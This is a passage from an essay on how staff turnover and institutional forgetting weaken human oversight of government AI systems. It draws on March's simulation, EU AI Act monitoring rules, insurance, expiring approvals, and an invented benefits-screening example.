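Learning stops once everybody agrees, whether or not they are right. Fast socialisation makes this happen early, because employees give up correct minority opinions before the organisation can learn from them. March then replaced some employees in each round with newcomers who had random opinions. Turnover made the code less accurate when socialisation was slow, but moderate turnover made it more accurate when socialisation was fast. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because they disagreed with the code.

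March also let the facts change over time. Without newcomers, everyone kept agreeing with a code that grew less accurate, much as an agency might keep trusting a system that has drifted. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which rebuilt the simulation with more realistic features, also found that low levels of turnover help and offset overly fast socialisation.

The simulation can't show how much turnover is safe for an AI oversight team, since a round doesn't correspond to any length of time. It also models 50 people with similar roles, whereas if only one official understands a system, replacing that official is a turnover of 100%. Finally, it assumes that the code survives every departure intact and that everyone can consult it, which research on real governments suggests is too optimistic.

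### How governments forget

Pollitt (2000) wrote that public institutions could store and retrieve more data than ever, yet many seemed to be losing their memories. In *Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?*, Pollitt (2009) asked whether newer forms of organisation remember less than traditional bureaucracies. He identified several ways in which they might, then searched published studies for evidence. For example, a traditional ministry had a central file registry and clerks who stayed for decades, while a project team of contractors may have neither.

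Agencies differ in how much they forget. *Explaining institutional amnesia in government* (Stark, 2019) argues that formal records account for only part of the difference, and that individuals' behaviour and the wider context in which they work also matter. According to a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), the study drew on 100 interviews with ministers, officials and public sector leaders involved in several public inquiries, including one into the 2009 bushfires in Victoria. It identified four explanations for the forgetting, each suggesting a different remedy for an AI deployment.

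| Explanation | How it could affect an AI deployment | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Churn of staff and structures | The team that chose the risk threshold moves elsewhere | A decision log that stays with the system |
| Absorptive capacity, the ability to take in knowledge | The new team has the test report but can't interpret it | Overlap between old and new staff |
| Strategic forgetting | An official leaves a legal doubt out of a briefing | A copy outside that official's control, for example with an auditor |
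| Historical storytelling | Nobody who remembers an old failure is left to talk about it | Regular discussion of past incidents with newcomers |

Interviewees mentioned staff turnover most often as a cause of lost knowledge. It may well be the main cause, but it is also easy to see and people can mention it without blaming anyone, whereas few officials would volunteer that they had chosen to forget something. Robodebt involved a good deal of strategic forgetting, which lower turnover would not have prevented.

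Some forgetting is useful. *Institutional Amnesia in Government* argues that a lack of memory has both advantages and disadvantages, and asks how much of it is enough. As in March's simulation, someone who doesn't know why everyone trusts a system may be the first to question whether that trust is justified.

### Storing a record and using it

A record helps a new overseer only if somebody wrote it and the overseer can find it, reads it and acts on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chances of these steps are 90%, 70%, 40% and 60%. The record then makes a difference about 15% of the time. Writing everything down would raise this only to about 17%, but doubling the chance that the overseer reads the record would raise it to about 30%. An agency that already writes most things down will therefore gain little from writing more.

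Handover files fail mainly because of who writes them. British financial rules require banks to take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager all the information they could reasonably expect to need. Such a rule makes it likely that a file exists, but the departing overseer, or staff who share responsibility for past mistakes, will often decide what goes into it. Michael Keenan's reassuring brief on Robodebt shows what they may leave out.

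A decision log avoids part of this problem because officials write each entry when they make the decision, before they know whether it will turn out badly, so they have less to hide. A useful entry for an AI system would give the alternatives that the overseer rejected, the evidence, and a condition for reconsidering. For example, an entry might include "We accept a 3% error rate while staff can check every flagged case within five days." An entry that reads only "threshold approved" doesn't preserve the reason for the decision. The log also needs some access controls, since a detailed account of what passes review could help a later government exploit the rules, as in Peterson's model.

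Algorithm registers publish some of this information. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. Britain announced in February 2024 that its central departments would have to register their algorithmic tools, but in November the *Guardian* reported that none had registered an AI system since. Departments began publishing more entries in December. An empty register may be worse than none if a successor assumes that unlisted systems don't exist.

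A register can also list systems without explaining them. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that decides its system falls within a high-risk category but poses no significant risk must enter it in a public database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, deleted the field for a short summary of the provider's reasons. The provider must still document its assessment, and national authorities can ask for it. Someone who takes over the system at a public agency can look up which exemption the provider relied on, but must find out elsewhere why it applied.

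It is even clearer that people underuse lessons databases. NASA's inspector general found in 2012 that the agency's project managers rarely consulted or contributed to its database, although NASA's rules required them to do both. GAO has criticised US agencies for not collecting lessons from AI purchases, and those agencies could have the same problem if they simply build databases. Maven's officials did better by putting lessons into the next contract.

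Preserving old model versions would let an overseer's successor test how they behaved. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents the weights from being permanently lost, but it doesn't give former customers the right to run a retired model. A cheaper option for a public agency is to keep a few hundred past cases together with the old model's outputs. The agency can't use these records to test the old model on anything new, but it can use them to find which cases a replacement model decides differently.

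### Making later results matter to the overseer

Tying an overseer's tenure to a project milestone directly lengthens their time horizon. If the overseer in the earlier audit example had to stay until the end of year two, their chance of still being in the job when the loss occurred would rise from 13% to 36%. The audit's value to them would then rise from 4.6 to 12.8, which is more than its cost of 10.

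If an overseer's term is tied to a milestone, the milestone should come after evidence about the system is available, such as an independent review of its first year in use. An overseer who may leave after the launch has an incentive to launch early. British guidance encourages departments to change a senior responsible owner only when a distinct phase of the project ends. But how long defence owners stayed in post, on average, showed no clear trend for most of the past decade, so the guidance has had no obvious effect there. Officials can still resign or accept a promotion, and a department may have good reasons to remove one who is doing badly.

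An organisation can also hold people responsible after they leave. Under British rules in place since 2014, the senior responsible owners of major projects are expected to explain their own decisions to parliamentary committees. A decision log preserves knowledge and also improves incentives, because it would make it easier to trace a failure to a former overseer. In the audit example, that overseer had to expect at least 17% of the usual blame. However, officials who fear later blame may write less down, or refuse useful systems that carry any risk.

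Deferred pay can make overseers lose money if a system fails after they leave. Suppose the overseer in the example would lose a bonus if the system failed in year four. The bonus would have to be about 6, in the same units as the audit's cost of 10, to make the audit worthwhile. If investigators traced only half of such failures, it would have to be about 12. The share-award evidence discussed earlier supports the general mechanism, since chief executives invested less in quarters when more of their shares vested.

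Companies can also recover money they have already paid. Wells Fargo's board took back $28 million from John Stumpf in April 2017, six months after he retired as chief executive, over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. That required a national scandal and a willing board. American stock exchange rules now require listed companies to recover some executive pay, but only when they have to correct their financial statements. An AI system could harm thousands of people without triggering those rules. Deferred pay is even less relevant to ministers, who don't receive performance bonuses.

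### Insurance against distant losses

Insurance could make future losses matter to current managers without anyone having to work out who was to blame. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) quotes the accident researcher John Downer, who argues that short management tenures make it hard to hold organisations to preventing very rare accidents. An insurer can turn part of the expected loss from such accidents into a higher premium, which the current manager has to pay.

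In the audit example, suppose an insurer covers the system for four years and adds the expected loss to the premium unless the overseer orders the audit. The surcharge would be about 9.3 at the start of each year. An overseer with a 40% chance of leaving each year would expect to pay about 19.7 in surcharges, in today's money, and so would rather spend 10 on the audit.

This works only if the insurer can tell who has ordered an audit. If it charges everyone the same premium, the overseer loses even the original incentive of 4.6, because the insurer will pay for the loss. This is *moral hazard*, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Insurers can limit it by inspecting customers, setting safety conditions and making them pay part of each loss. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. American government programmes that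 back private insurance against terrorism and nuclear accidents charge essentially flat rates, so they do little to reward individual care.

The length of the policy also matters, because an insurer that covers only year one has no reason to charge for a fault that will cause no loss until year four. Annual policies therefore work better for risks that could cause a loss at any time, such as a leak of personal data, than for faults that take years to appear.

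Insurers also employ people with short horizons. Trout warns of "underwriter hazard", in which the staff who sell policies are rewarded for bringing in business now and leave the long-term consequences to their successors. Trout thinks insurance regulation controls this fairly well. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, which implies a failure about once in 200 years. But that requirement covers only one year, and it protects the insurer's solvency, not the people a customer's AI system might harm.

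Trout recommends compulsory insurance for developers of the most advanced AI, limited to catastrophic risks. Ideally, the insured companies would jointly own an insurer that specialises in AI. They would then have a reason to watch each other, since one company's disaster would cost them all money. The proposal rests on theory and on experience in other industries, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The proposal is also less useful for ministries, because national governments often bear their own losses instead of buying insurance.

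### Approvals that expire

Better incentives affect an overseer's next decision, but they may leave an old approval untouched for years. If the approval has an expiry date, the system loses its authorisation unless someone renews it, so somebody has to make and sign the decision to keep using it.

Turnover can improve that decision. At the 28% annual departure rate used earlier, an official who approves a system has a 52% chance of still holding the post after two years and a 19% chance after five. Officials who review their own approvals may not want to find a mistake. A new official has less to defend and can blame any fault on a predecessor. But a new official who knows little about the system may find it easiest to sign whatever the staff have prepared, so reapproval works best alongside a good log.

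Expiry dates have a mixed record elsewhere. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that would close its regulatory agencies unless legislators renewed them, and dozens of American states followed. Several later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Such reviews can still be useful, since they can improve an agency without closing it, but routine renewal can become burdensome.

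An agency with 100 AI systems and a two-year limit would have to review 50 systems a year. Four reviewers with 200 working days each could spend 16 days on each system. If the limit applied only to the 20 most consequential systems, they could spend 80 days on each. But those systems are also the hardest for the agency to do without. If expiry would stop benefit payments, everybody knows that the minister will renew, and the review becomes a formality. The agency needs a workable fallback, such as checking a random sample of claims by hand.

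Governments can postpone expiry dates as easily as other deadlines. If the rules let an overseer extend an approval by a few months but required a published reason, repeated extensions would at least be visible.

### Monitoring and record-keeping under the EU AI Act

European law relies more on continuous monitoring than on expiry. *Post-market monitoring* is a provider's duty to keep collecting and reviewing evidence about a system after it is in use. *Article 72* of the AI Act, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk systems to do this "throughout their lifetime". Providers must use the evidence to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and must write a monitoring plan. Unlike a handover file, this duty doesn't depend on any one overseer remembering it.

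The amending regulation postponed most of the high-risk rules, as the Commission had proposed in November 2025. These dates are current as of December 2026.

| What happens | Date |
|---|---|
| The amending regulation entered into force | 27 July 2026 |
| The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans | By 2 September 2027 |
| Main rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
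| Main rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | By 2 August 2030 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. The monitoring duty is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed chapter contains the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk and the standards that providers must monitor against, so the duty has little to apply to until December 2027.

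If a high-risk system is already in use when the main rules begin to apply, its operators come under the Act only after a significant change to its design. A private company could therefore run an old system indefinitely without these duties, and it has a reason to avoid major improvements. Public authorities can do this only until August 2030. If VioGén counts as a high-risk AI system under the Act, it could reach that deadline 23 years after its launch. Even then, the monitoring duty won't cover the sensitive operational data of police forces, which may be the best evidence of the system's errors.

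Monitoring also depends on the vendor, who may lose a customer by reporting a serious fault. An agency that relies on the vendor's reports sees only part of the vendor's record, like the overseers in the earlier reputation models. The agency can reduce the risk of missing a serious fault by collecting its own figures on errors and appeals.

The Act's *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to keep its technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after it puts the system on the market or into service. Because the period starts at launch, it can end while the system is still in use. A system that began operating in 2028 could lose its original documents in 2038 and run for another nine years before it was as old as VioGén is now. The duty is to the authorities, so an agency that wants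 copies for its own future overseers should ask for them in the contract.

Under the Act, certificates from independent assessors expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. But most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that screen benefit claims, don't need one because their providers assess themselves. The deployments most like Robodebt will therefore have continuous monitoring but no date by which an outsider must approve them again.

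### Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

An overseer who knows about a fault and wants to act on it may still keep quiet to avoid being dismissed. Long fixed terms are meant to prevent this. The US comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves for 15 years. The president nominates comptrollers general, but only Congress can remove them. They can't be reappointed, so they have less reason to please a president, and for most of the term they can expect to still be in office when today's problems become visible.

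The handover at the end is harder to secure. Gene Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, during a clash with the White House, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025). As the law required, he chose an acting successor from within GAO, Orice Williams Brown, who had worked there for more than three decades. GAO's *Acting Comptroller General of the United States* explains that she has the full powers of the post until the Senate confirms someone. A GAO organisation chart (2026) shows that she was still acting head in June. GAO therefore kept an experienced leader, but she could be replaced whenever the president and Senate agreed on a nominee.

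Legal protection also depends on people respecting it. *The changing of GAO's guard*, by CREW, an American group that campaigns for government ethics, warns that a president might try to interfere unlawfully. It cites Trump's attempt to dismiss the head of the US Copyright Office, who challenged her removal in court.

Agencies that enforce the law lost much of this protection in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, a president could dismiss one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and she sued. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the FTC exercises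 executive power, so the president must be able to remove its leaders at will. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But dozens of agencies have similar protections, and these are now legally precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The main exception so far is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Court upheld protection for the Fed's governors on the same day because of the bank's distinct history.

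Before the ruling, staggered terms limited how quickly one president could replace a commission. With five members on seven-year terms, only about three seats would normally expire during a four-year presidency. Now a president can probably dismiss all five members in a day. Staggered terms still keep the seats from all expiring at once, and publicly dismissing members may hurt a president politically, but staggered terms no longer guarantee continuity.

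A future American AI commission that wrote binding rules and took companies to court would almost certainly fall under the new doctrine. A body that only tested models and published findings would have a stronger case for protection, since the Court didn't define the limits of executive power. A body inside Congress, like GAO, is better protected still, but it can't order a company to withdraw a model. Congress may have to choose between an overseer with strong powers and one the president can't dismiss.

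The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require Senate approval for more posts, or forbid a commission to act without a minimum number of members or a large majority. Such rules could stop a president from using a commission alone, but they could also paralyse it. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers, could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump removed a member, leaving it with too few members to act. If an AI overseer were paralysed in the same way, the companies it oversees may benefit.

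None of this affects other countries, and more job security for overseers isn't always better. Long-serving Italian mayors attracted fewer bidders for public works, so an overseer whom nobody can dismiss still needs outside scrutiny.

### Three measures in one benefits system

An invented example shows how some of these measures would work together. In January 2027, a ministry starts using a vendor's AI system to select benefit claims that staff must check before paying. Each year the system screens 100,000 honest claims and wrongly flags 3,000 of them. The error rate is 3% both for the 10,000 claims from people with irregular earnings and for the rest. The minister accepts these errors because staff can clear a flagged claim within five days.

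At the start of year two, a new minister halves the checking team to save money, and the wait grows to six weeks. At the start of year three, the vendor replaces the model. The new model wrongly flags 9% of people with irregular earnings and about 2.3% of everyone else. The total is still 3,000 errors, with 900 in the first group and 2,100 in the second.

The ministry has a decision log, monthly monitoring and an approval that expires after three years.

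| Measure | New minister's cut, year two | Vendor's update, year three |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Catches it if someone reads that the 3% error rate was acceptable only with five-day checks | Misses it, but preserves the old error rates for comparison |
| Monthly monitoring | Misses it if the ministry tracks only accuracy; catches it if it also tracks waiting times | Misses it if the ministry tracks only total errors; catches it if it separates the groups |
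| Three-year expiry | Could catch it, but two years late | Could catch it, but a year late, after 600 more errors among people with irregular earnings |

The minister's cut also weakens the monitoring. After the update, wrong flags among people with irregular earnings rise from 25 a month to 75, which is easy to notice once the results are in. But the ministry learns that a flag was wrong only when staff check the claim. If checks take five days, it would have complete results for the first month after about five weeks, when the new model would have wrongly flagged about 60 more people in this group than the old one. If checks take six weeks, it would have those results after about ten weeks, when about 125 more people would have been wrongly flagged.

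If the ministry is in the European Union, the AI Act may not help in time. The system was in use before December 2027, so the Act's high-risk duties will apply to it in 2029 only if the new model counts as a significant change in design. Otherwise the ministry and vendor have until August 2030 to comply, which gives the vendor a reason to describe the update as minor.

All three measures could miss claimants who give up. A claimant who can't wait six weeks may withdraw, and staff then never finish the check or record an error. If enough people do this, the measured error rate could fall while the system does more harm. The ministry would have to contact a sample of people who dropped their claims and ask why to find these cases.
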